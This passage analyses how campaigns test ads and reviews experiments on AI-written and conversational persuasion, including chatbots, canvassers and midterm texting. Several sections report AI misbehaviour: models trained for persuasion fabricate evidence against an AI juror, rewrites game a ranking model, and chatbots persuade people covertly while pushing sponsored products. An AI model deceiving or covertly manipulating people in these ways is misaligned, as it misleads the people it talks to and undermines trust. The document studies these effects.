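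Ratings of the ads themselves are harder to interpret. To choose an ad, a campaign needs to know that ads with higher average ratings have larger effects. Researchers often defend ratings by showing that people who find a message persuasive also tend to change their views, but a correlation across people can't establish this. It could arise because some people like most ads and are easily persuaded. The higher-rated ad could still be less persuasive, both among those people and among everyone else.

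Even a real change of opinion may not lead to action. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their earlier research on AI conversations, which found that effects on attitudes and behaviour could be uncorrelated. Conversations packed with information are good at changing attitudes, but they did less to get people to take political action. This conflicts with O'Keefe's reassuring result, perhaps because signing a petition or giving money takes effort as well as agreement. A campaign that wants donations or turnout should measure those directly if it can.

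### Paid attention and unequal reach

Survey companies pay people to watch an ad, while television viewers can leave the room. A survey therefore measures how well an ad persuades people who watch it, but not how well it holds attention at home. Suppose ad A gains 1.5 points among people who watch it, and ad B gains 1 point. If 20% of the audience at home watches A and 40% watches B, the average effect is 0.3 points for A and 0.4 points for B. A campaign that relied on the survey would choose the less effective ad, even though the survey measured both effects correctly.

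The problem is worse for messages that take a lot of time. The median political conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' study lasted 14 minutes, and participants earned about £12 an hour. The researchers acknowledge that conversations this long would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025) reviews evidence that messages differ much more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. Popular online content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one.

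The total effect of a message is the number of exposures multiplied by the average effect of each. Given the spread found among the 2020 presidential ads, an ad two standard deviations above average is about 1.8 times as persuasive as the average ad. An average video that reached 50 times as many people as that ad would have about 28 times its total effect. Audience size is therefore the first thing to check when choosing which posts to study for their influence on the public.

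Tappin's argument applies less well to a campaign that pays for its audience. Each extra viewing costs money, so making an ad 50% more persuasive is worth as much as getting 50% more airtime for the same money. For unpaid posts, a campaign might gain more by testing which version people share, as long as the version that spreads doesn't appeal only to supporters.

### When both campaigns test

Even a gain that fully survives outside the test may not help a campaign beat its opponent. If two campaigns with the same budget both test their ads, the gains cancel out and the margin doesn't change. Either campaign would still risk losing ground if it stopped testing, just as it would if it stopped advertising.

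No experiment seems to have compared elections in which only one campaign tests its ads with elections in which both do. Blumenau and Lauderdale's 19-point gap in support for a sugar tax gives some idea of what might happen, because it came from strengthening one side's argument while weakening the other's. If both sides' choices mattered equally, each accounted for about 9.5 points, and support would be the same whether both sides used their strongest arguments or both used their weakest.

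Access to the tools also matters. Several companies sell message tests, so a campaign that one turns away can usually go to another. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that control of persuasive AI could be more concentrated. Even if both sides could use the best systems, the companies that built them could decide which positions the systems argue for.

The gains may also not cancel out exactly, because campaigns respond to each other. Hewitt and colleagues note that an ad about a candidate's experience may work differently depending on whether the opponent has just attacked that experience. An ad that won its test could therefore lose its advantage once the other side airs a good reply, even if the original test was sound. To find out, the campaign would have to test its drafts again on people who had also seen the reply.

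## Messages written by AI

A language model can write a hundred versions of an advertisement in the time a consultant takes to write one. In terms of the selection formula, μ + τ × ρ × m(k), a model could give a campaign more drafts to test (a larger k), better drafts on average (a higher μ), or drafts that differ more from each other (a larger τ).

### What free drafts would be worth

In Hewitt and colleagues' simulations, campaigns paid $15,000 for each draft. Suppose AI drafts cost nothing and are as good and varied as professional ones. Under the earlier assumptions, with a spread of 0.51 times the average effect, a campaign with $1 million could then test 20 drafts on 1,700 people each, instead of five on 2,800. Testing would win it about 55% more votes, up from 31% when it pays for drafts. A campaign with $5 million could test 50 drafts on 2,800 people each, and its gain would rise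 from 63% to 79%.

Small campaigns would benefit too. Testing five free drafts on 717 people each would cost about $9,000 and would pay off for any advertising budget above about $36,000.

Testing would still cost $2.50 per respondent, and a campaign that picks at random from a million AI drafts can expect to air one of average quality. Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* that AI has moved the bottleneck in advertising from writing messages to evaluating them.

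### Is the average AI message more persuasive?

Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on 4,829 Americans in late 2022 for *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*. In the first, GPT-3 wrote 50 messages in favour of banning smoking in public places, and people recruited online wrote another 50, with a $100 bonus for the most persuasive. One group of participants read AI messages, another read human messages, and a third read AI messages that other people had picked as the best of five. The second experiment repeated this for a ban on assault weapons, using the slightly newer GPT-3.5. The table shows how far each kind of message moved support on a 0–100 scale, compared with an irrelevant message.

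| Message | Smoking ban | Assault weapons ban |
|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 3.62 | 1.81 |
| Written by a person | 3.36 | 2.35 |
| Chosen by a person from five AI drafts | 5.04 | 2.35 |

The AI messages did slightly better than the human ones on smoking and slightly worse on guns, but neither difference was statistically significant. On guns, the confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.74 to 0.70 points, so the AI messages could have been 30% better than the human ones, or much worse. In the third experiment, which had no human messages, AI messages on four other policies moved support by an average of 3.15 points.

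Readers rated the AI messages as better informed and more logical, and the human messages as angrier and more reliant on storytelling. About 94% of those who read the AI messages on guns thought a human had written them. The AI messages were more persuasive to people who already supported the policy. Robb Willer, one of the researchers, says in Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* that effects of this size wouldn't "destabilize society". He worries more that someone could flood social media with such messages.

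These writers were amateurs and the models were early. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger models write more persuasive messages. It used 24 models, from one with 70 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose sizes are undisclosed. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten American policy issues, making 720 messages in all. In April and May 2024, 25,982 people read one of these messages, a human-written message or nothing, and then gave their opinion on the issue.

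A model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 percentage points. Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains shrank as size increased, and some models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as the two leading models. No model's messages were significantly more persuasive than the human-written ones, which earlier research had found to be persuasive.

Much of the larger models' advantage may come from basic competence. Hackenburg and colleagues scored the messages on whether they were legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. After adjusting for these scores, model size no longer predicted persuasiveness. The leading models already had perfect scores, so they had no more to gain from basic competence. However, the researchers hadn't designed the experiment to find out why larger models persuade better, and the scores may only reflect some other skill.

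Predictions for bigger models depend on the curve used to extend the results. The best-fitting curve levels off and implies that a model with 30 trillion parameters would be only 1.25 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion. A power law, which fits slightly worse, implies a gain of as much as 5 points. Developers have since replaced GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus with several newer generations and have changed how they train models, so neither curve is a reliable guide to how persuasive current models' messages are.

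*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, published in December 2025, combined 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The pooled difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 0–100 scale, the difference is half a point, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.3 points. That interval is wide compared with effects of 2 to 4 points in Bai and colleagues' experiments.

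The pooled figure is also a poor summary of the effect of single messages. More than half of the participants had conversations instead of reading a message. All seven comparisons of single messages used GPT-4 or older models, two came from Bai and colleagues, and two others measured only readers' opinions of how effective a message was. The results also varied far more than sampling error would explain.

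### Choosing a model or choosing a message

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, which message people read mattered much more than which model wrote it. The true effects of messages by the same model on the same issue had a standard deviation of 3.42 points, compared with 0.98 points among models of the same size. The best of ten messages would therefore be about 5.3 points better than the average message, while the best of ten similar-sized models would be about 1.5 points better than the average model.

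Relative to their average effect, the AI messages don't seem to have varied in persuasiveness much more than professional campaign ads do. The spread between messages was 0.59 times the average effect, compared with the 0.51 that Hewitt and colleagues found for campaign ads. That ratio may be lower among competent messages, because the small models sometimes wrote incoherent ones.

Results from Bai and colleagues' third group indicate how much a campaign might gain by having people choose among AI drafts without testing them. Across the two policies, the chosen messages were 0.94 points more persuasive than the AI messages people didn't choose, with an interval from −0.01 to 1.88. If those messages varied as much as Hackenburg and colleagues', always picking the best of five would have gained about 4 points. People's choices would then have a correlation of only about 0.24 with the messages'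 true effects, which is better than guessing but misses most of the gain possible with a proper test.

### Which phone ad do people prefer?

The evidence for AI looks stronger in *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), which has "persuasion superiority" in its full title. In the first study, 400 people judged one-line ads for a fictional phone, written by people or by GPT-3.5 to suit particular personalities. Neither kind of ad did clearly better. In the second, 800 people each saw two complete ads for the phone side by side, one made by people and one by newer AI models, and picked the one they preferred. About 59% picked the AI ad.

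The study had four pairs of ads, each built around one persuasive technique. The AI ad won 63% of choices when the pair appealed to authority, 62.5% when it appealed to the product's popularity and 59.5% when it appealed to reason. It won 51.5% when the pair stressed scarcity, which is too close to 50% to show which ad people preferred. Even with 800 participants, we can't learn much about AI ads in general from only four pairs. If AI and human ads were equally good on average, AI would still win all three of the pairs with a clear winner one time in eight. Before the test, a researcher had also picked each AI ad from the output of three models.

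Among people who recognised the AI ads as AI, 50.3% preferred the AI ad and 49.7% preferred the human ad, which is a tie. Meguellati and colleagues also claim that the AI ads won in this group, but they compare the 50.3% with the human ads' overall share of 40.9%. The study measured which ad people said they preferred for a phone nobody could buy, and didn't measure whether either ad made people want the phone more than no ad would.

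### Field experiments with clicks and sales

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven field experiments at a large international online retailer in 2023 and 2024, two of which tested AI in advertising. In one, the retailer sent promotional notifications to the phones of 13.7 million customers. The control group received messages from a pool of about 2,000 written by staff. In the other group, about 40% of customers received AI-written messages, in nearly 2.7 million versions. The second experiment used AI to rewrite the titles of Google ads for half of 1.2 million products. Neither use of AI had a detectable effect on sales.

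Even these experiments could have missed a useful improvement. The reported variation in customers' spending suggests a 95% confidence interval of roughly plus or minus 5% of sales for the notifications. Only 40% of the treatment group received AI messages, so the messages could have raised or lowered sales to those customers by about 13% without producing a significant result. For the Google titles, the equivalent figure is about 8%.

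AI raised the retailer's sales more when the alternative was little or nothing. A chatbot that answered shoppers' questions increased sales by up to 16.3% compared with only an automatic notice that customer service was unavailable.

Lee and colleagues, all but one of whom work at Meta, found a much larger advantage for AI messages. They sent 5.1 million people one promotional email in 50 versions, ten written by people and 40 by AI. The best AI version had a 45.1% higher open rate than the best human one. In two smaller experiments, the best AI message outperformed the best human one by 46.7% for phone notifications and 36.2% for another email.

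The retailer's experiments compared AI and human messages without first selecting the best ones, whereas Lee and colleagues compared the best of each. In Lee and colleagues' study, the average AI email wasn't clearly better than the average human email, and at most 20 of the 40 AI emails beat that human average. AI wrote all of the top six emails, but because it wrote 80% of the emails tested, this would happen about one time in four even if AI and human drafts were equally good.

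Choosing from more drafts can't easily explain a 45% lead by itself, though. Figures from the researchers' simulations imply that the best human email did only about 2% better than the average human one. Most versions performed about equally well, but a few AI versions did far better. This looks more like the fat tails at Bing than a bell curve, and suggests that AI gave the company emails that varied more in performance. Luck is unlikely to account for much of the lead, because each version went to roughly 34,000 recipients in the first round.

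The value of the better emails is less clear, because Lee and colleagues report opens and other engagement, which are only proxies for sales. The gain may also fade as the style becomes familiar, as the gain from the Obama campaign's yellow highlighting did. The experiment didn't test ordinary AI drafts, so it can't separate the benefit of using AI from the benefit of the process that refined these emails.

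### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

NHPR based its conclusion that AI ads "didn't sway voters" in the midterms on interviews with strategists and voters and on who won. Strategists can judge whether an ad was memorable or looked poorly made, and the election results are evidence against very large effects. If AI ads routinely moved support by 10 points, fewer of the candidates who used them would probably have lost.

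Smaller effects would not show up in the election results. The Wesleyan Media Project estimates that $187 million was spent on AI ads. At $200 per vote, the price for ordinary Senate ads, that would gain about 935,000 votes. If AI ads were 20% less effective, they would gain 187,000 fewer votes, and that loss would be spread over many contests whose results also depended on the candidates, the parties and the news. And because almost all the spending supported Republicans, comparing candidates who used AI ads with those who didn't would largely mean comparing Republicans with Democrats.

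In the Texas Republican Senate primary, an ad supporting Ken Paxton showed his opponent, John Cornyn, dancing with a Democratic congresswoman, and Paxton won. His campaign and supporters then made several deepfake ads about the Democrat James Talarico, and Paxton lost. Neither result shows whether AI ads helped or hurt him, because we don't know how he would have done with ordinary ads. A campaign could test this by filming a script, making an AI version of it, and randomly showing people one of the two or a placebo.

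### Can a model replace the test?

If a language model could predict which message would be most persuasive, campaigns wouldn't have to pay respondents to test them. The predictions wouldn't need to be very accurate, because a model can score far more drafts than a campaign could test on people. If a model's scores had a correlation of only 0.3 with the true effects of 1,000 presidential ads, the top-scoring ad would be about 39% better than average, compared with a 25% gain from testing ten drafts on 717 people each.

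Lee and colleagues trained a small language model on past A/B tests to rank messages. A larger model wrote five variants of a human-written email, the small model ranked them, and the larger model used the ranking to write five more. Human reviewers approved the best before the test.

The small model ranked the winning email 19th out of 50, and the email it ranked first came 43rd in the test. None of its top ten was among the six emails that beat the best human version. Its top 30 included five of those six, which Lee and colleagues present as evidence that the model can help choose which drafts to test. This evidence is weak, because 30 emails picked at random would include at least five of the six about 22% of the time. The model may be better at rejecting bad drafts than these figures suggest, because it had already helped to screen the AI emails. We can also infer little from this result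 about how well larger, general-purpose models would predict.

For now, Lee and colleagues recommend using predictions to choose a varied set of drafts, then testing those on people. Their test starts by sending every version equally often, then shifts toward the ones that seem to be winning. In a simulation with 100,000 recipients, this method lost about 65% fewer opens to weaker versions than an equal split, but it was no better at finding a winner.

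Lee and colleagues also tested what happens when AI keeps rewriting messages to raise their scores from the model that ranks them. They checked the results with an independent model, trained on separate experiments. One round of rewriting improved the drafts according to both models. After a second round, the average score from the ranking model rose slightly, from 0.32 to 0.33, but the independent model's score fell from 0.36 to 0.22, and it fell again after a third. The rewrites were increasingly fitted to the ranking model's mistakes, so the researchers used only one round in the field.

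## AI systems prompted and trained to persuade in conversation

A single message written by AI is about as persuasive as one written by a person. In a conversation, a model can also answer objections and keep adding arguments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), some people read a 200-word message from a model and others discussed the issue with the same model. Conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 2.94 percentage points (41%) more than its messages did. With the larger GPT-4.5, the advantage was 3.60 points (52%). Argyle and colleagues' smaller experiments had not found this advantage.

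### How much each improvement adds

The experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 0–100 scale, discussed it by text with a model that argued for it, then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average, which took about nine minutes.

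The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. To learn what made some conversations more persuasive, the researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its instructions and whether it had information about the participant.

| Change | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| Picking each reply with a reward model, open models | 2.32 |
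| Picking each reply with a reward model, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 |

The benefit of scale was clearest among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. Among commercial models, whose developers use different and undisclosed methods, ten times the computation added only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or xAI's Grok 3 (9.1), although both are thought to be much larger. In a direct comparison, it also moved opinion by 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers attribute this difference to OpenAI's post-training, an explanation that assumes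 the two versions are otherwise alike. By their estimates, a hundredfold increase in computation would add slightly less, about 3.2 points.

The reward model in the table is a second model that scores the chatbot's replies. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much people would change their minds. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This method repeats best-of-k selection throughout the conversation, using predictions instead of tests. It raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. People with modest computing resources could therefore build a chatbot about as persuasive as a leading commercial model of the previous year.

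Reply selection helped commercial models less, perhaps because their draft replies were more alike. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations didn't clearly help. This may be due to the winner's curse, since some of those conversations probably looked persuasive because the participants were easy to persuade.

None of the three methods tested for using personal data added more than 1 point. One method trained the reward model on people's demographics, politics and stated reasons for their views, so crude prompts can't fully explain the small gain.

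To estimate the effect of combining the improvements, the researchers used machine learning to pick the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, or 69% more than average. The predictions for each conversation came from data on other conversations, which largely avoids the winner's curse. But the average includes small, weak models. The 500 conversations were only about 35% more persuasive than those with the March 2025 GPT-4o.

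### Against laypeople, debaters and canvassers

In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared leading models with several kinds of human persuader. Participants discussed one of ten UK policy proposals by text, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The table shows how much each persuader changed opinions, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

| Persuader | Effect (percentage points) |
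|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The tournament was a human version of best-of-k selection. Over four rounds, 1,154 laypeople tried to persuade strangers, and the researchers invited roughly the top tenth to compete against AI. The winners were 2.5 points (53%) more persuasive than random laypeople.

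Most of that gain probably didn't come from selection. The researchers estimate that the standard deviation among persuaders of the same kind was only about 0.7 points. Picking the top tenth would therefore gain about 1.2 points even if the tournament ranked persuaders perfectly. The actual ranking was much less accurate, because the winners had held only about 13 conversations each. If individual responses have a standard deviation of 20 points, as assumed earlier for ads, each persuader's score had a standard error of about 5.5 points, and selection would have gained less than 0.2 points.

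The winners had other advantages over the random laypeople. They had practised for about three hours in the tournament, knew the issues four days in advance, earned twice the hourly pay and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The spread among laypeople may also be wider than 0.7 points, and some of the 2.5-point difference may be luck. But even if perfect selection explained the whole difference, that would imply a spread of about 1.4 points, and the best of a thousand laypeople would reach only about 9.3 points.

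The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. After they lost to the AI, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but the estimated improvement in persuasion from a direct comparison was only 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5). Coaching may have helped a little, but they were still 4.1 points behind the AI.

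The AI lost its whole advantage when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, whereas the coached debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the AI wrote about 55 words per message and took about as long to reply as the debaters, the estimated difference in persuasiveness was zero, give or take about 1.7 points. The researchers changed length and speed together, so we can't tell which mattered more.

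The rules also slowed people down by preventing them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, both of which a campaign worker could do. Face-to-face persuaders may lose some of their skill in a text chat. The experiment shows only that AI is better at persuading strangers in this kind of typed conversation.

### More claims, and less accurate ones

A model that writes five times as much can make many more factual claims. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the instructions that produced the most claims were also the most persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more opinion change. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasiveness between conditions, and 75% among commercial models. Instructions to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values or ask sympathetic questions worked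 less well than instructions to supply information. Telling the model to appeal to moral values worked less well than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

An AI fact-checker with web search rated 81% of the models' claims as more true than false, and its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. But several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information to make its case, its claims per conversation rose from fewer than 10 to more than 25, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. The March 2025 version was also about 12.5 points less accurate than the earlier, less persuasive one. Using the reward model to pick replies lowered the accuracy of open models by 2.2 points.

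Larger open models were both more persuasive and more accurate than smaller ones, and training on past conversations improved accuracy by 4.9 points without clearly changing how persuasive the models were. A trade-off between persuasion and accuracy appeared mainly when the researchers pushed models to supply more information, or when developers changed them in undisclosed ways.

In the 500 conversations chosen for maximum persuasion, the AI made 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. People in those 500 conversations therefore received about three times as many accurate claims as average and about seven times as many inaccurate ones.

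The inaccurate claims don't seem to have been especially persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, its persuasive effect fell by 0.7 points, a difference that could easily be chance. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. Across all conditions, though, conversations with more inaccurate claims weren't more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

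Inaccurate claims don't seem to have been less persuasive either. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. With only 13 conditions, the gap means little by itself. Better evidence is that the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

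The number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness. The figures for coaching imply that the debaters ended up making about 4.6 claims per conversation, while the AI restricted to human speed made about 12, yet the two were equally persuasive. The restricted AI also seemed less understanding and less enjoyable to talk to than the unrestricted one, so fewer claims may not be the only reason it lost its advantage.

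Telling a model to use information doesn't always make it more persuasive, either. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave seven models either a plain instruction to persuade or the information instruction from the 2025 experiments. The information instruction raised the effect of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 points but lowered the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. On average across the seven models, it made no clear difference. A campaign that found the best prompt for one model would have to test it again after switching to another.

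Chen and colleagues also used AI to rate each conversation for ten persuasive strategies. Calls to action, such as urging someone to phone their representative, had the strongest association with opinion change, and citing sources and numbers had almost none. However, the calls to action may not have caused the change, because a chatbot may be more likely to make them once the other person has started to agree. The ratings measured how prominent the evidence was rather than the number of claims, so they don't directly contradict the earlier result.

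### Training a model to change minds

The reward model in the 2025 experiments only chose among replies that the chatbot had already drafted. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the chatbot itself to make successful behaviour more likely. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used it to train small models to persuade another AI model acting as a juror, and no people took part.

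The cases came from historical trials at London's Old Bailey. The model played the prosecutor and was supposed to use only the evidence on record. Its reward was the increase in the juror's estimated probability of convicting. With a stubborn juror who started at 10%, one model raised that probability by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 afterwards. After training, it also invented more than six pieces of evidence per case, up from about one.

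The models were not instructed to fabricate claims, but they were rewarded as much for a false argument as for an equally persuasive true one. When the researchers penalised dishonest and coercive tactics, the two models they trained used 55–57% fewer of them, but became only about 26–27% more persuasive than before training. Teaching the models to recognise fabricated claims made them very good at it, but they still used about as many dishonest and coercive tactics as before.

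An AI juror may be much easier to fool with invented evidence than a person, or may have different weaknesses, so the rise from 49 to 86 points can't be compared with the effects on people. Lee and colleagues' rewritten emails showed that a model can learn to score higher with an AI judge without improving by an independent standard. Wei and colleagues also used the same model as the juror and as the auditor that looked for fabrications, so the fabrication counts depend on that model's judgement.

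*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* had people judge the results, but they read texts instead of having conversations. The researchers first trained a small Llama model on conspiracy websites so that it would stop refusing to write persuasive text. They then trained it on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments in which one had changed people's minds more than the other. The 835 American participants read texts on ten issues from the model after one of these stages, from GPT-4, or from a neutral source.

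Training on persuasive arguments increased the average opinion change from 0.10 to 0.18 points on the rating scale, and the final training stage had no clear further effect. But 0.10 is a poor baseline because it comes from a version of Llama trained on conspiracy websites. The study didn't test a version that skipped that stage, so we can't tell how much the persuasion training would improve an ordinary model. GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral ones, which is surprising given its results in other experiments and suggests that these texts or prompts were unusually weak. The researchers also didn't register their plans in advance.

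### Chatbots compared with advertisements

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether chatbots can change people's views of candidates, which are usually harder to change than views on policies. The experiments covered the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, 2,306 people talked for about six minutes on average with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. CBS News reports that, in conversations about policy, the Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters 2.3 points towards him.

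These effects are roughly three to five times the 0.85 points that Hewitt and colleagues found for an average presidential ad. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the chatbot figures cover only the other candidate's supporters, while the ad figure covers everyone. A six-minute conversation also takes far more time than a 30-second ad. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real campaigns.

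In August 2025, Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with a campaign video more directly by testing both in the same experiment. The issue was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their residents. The chatbots raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a video of 30 to 60 seconds. Across the four models tested, the increase ranged from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.

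The chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points on whether to raise the minimum wage. A technical fault left the video for that issue blank, so the researchers used the video's result from an earlier experiment, where it had moved opinion by 9.7 points, or 5.9 after they adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. The chatbots' effect was therefore 40% larger than the video's without the adjustment, or 130% larger with it.

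Beating one video on each issue doesn't show that chatbots are more persuasive than advertisements in general. If the immigration video was average, and such videos vary as much as the ads in the Swayable archive, about one video in six would be at least 50% more persuasive, enough to match the chatbots. A campaign could find such a video by testing several, though testing might also improve the chatbots.

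An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and short campaign videos had practically the same effect across three issues and 5,267 people. Chen and colleagues attribute the different results to more capable models. That is plausible, but they didn't test the old and new models side by side, and the two studies covered different issues.

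The same earlier study estimates that persuading a voter with a chatbot would cost $48 to $74, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, including the cost of reaching people, so a campaign would persuade 35% to 108% more voters for the same money. These estimates depend on how cheaply a campaign can get people to start a conversation and stay in it. The $100 is also only half the cost per vote that Sides and colleagues' figures imply for television in a Senate race.

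### Donations, petitions and purchases

Chatbots can also persuade people to act, though the best approach may be different. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes two studies in which models talked to 14,779 UK adults about eight causes and asked them to sign a real petition with their name and email address, or to donate money. Conversations full of information are less effective at this than at changing opinions, so Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI in their own fundraising experiment to explain what a donation would achieve.

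That experiment gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, and others to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI's advantage of 14.7 pence is large in relative terms, but people may be much more willing to give away part of a small bonus than to set up a monthly payment from their bank account.

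Persuasion can be even stronger when a chatbot helps people choose between similar products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book to keep from a large catalogue. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

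| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% |
| First in a chatbot's recommendations, described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warnings and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

Replacing a search page with a chatbot made little difference until the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. Labels didn't significantly reduce its influence. The chatbot was somewhat less persuasive when it concealed its aim, but only 15% of people reported noticing any bias.

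The chatbot had an easier task here than in a political argument. People had come to it for advice, most had no fixed preference, and they lost nothing by choosing a different book. About a third of people in every group kept their book when offered $1 instead, and persuasion didn't clearly change that share. The chatbot changed which books people chose, but there is no sign that it made them want a book more. A publisher could still gain a great deal from changing people's choices, mostly by taking sales from other publishers.

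### How long the effects last

In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month. According to an online summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, about a third of the effect of dialogues about candidates remained after more than a month.

In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the 2026 experiments in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI's lead over the human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 points.

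Opinion seems to drift back quickly at first and then more slowly. If an effect kept losing about 60% of its size every month, less than 1% would remain after five months, but about 14% of the AI's effect was left. This comparison is rough because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different models and issues. The effect on donations was less durable. When the researchers gave people another £1 after about four and a half months, those who had talked to the AI or the canvassers didn't donate detectably more.

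A lasting shift of 1.9 points is more than twice the immediate effect of an average presidential ad, although the conversations were about policies, on which opinions change more easily. Because the shift lasted for months, inattention or politeness towards the researchers is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since people had little reason to keep up a polite answer for that long. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would add to the effect or only restore it.

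### Texting voters in the 2026 midterms

Vector Political, a Democratic firm that uses AI to hold text conversations with voters, told CBS News that it had sent more than 3 million texts for the 2026 midterms, which led to more than 35,000 conversations. By those figures, about 1.2% of the texts started a conversation. The campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts and had about 400 conversations, or 1.7%.

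Vector also says that 10% to 20% of people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour. That could mean an hour of discussion or a few messages with long gaps between them. The people who reply are unlikely to be typical voters, whereas nearly everyone in the experiments completed the conversation because they were paid.

The firm trains its AI in deep canvassing, which relies on long, sympathetic listening. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, models told to use deep canvassing were less persuasive than models just told to persuade. Campaigns may have other reasons to prefer it. Convos.ai, which supplies the technology, scores each voter's support for the candidate from 0 to 100, so campaigns know whom to contact again. It also limits the AI to material the campaign has provided, which should reduce invented facts but may leave the AI with fewer claims to make.

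A rough calculation shows how much the low reply rate matters. Suppose each of Vector's 35,000 conversations moved support by 3 points, about what Lin and colleagues found in the American experiment. That would add about 1,050 votes at first, and about 350 a month later if two-thirds of the effect faded. If each text cost 5 cents, sending 3 million would cost $150,000, or about $143 per vote at first and $430 after a month, excluding the firm's fee. That is somewhat cheaper at first than the $200 per vote for Senate television ads, but much more expensive after a month.

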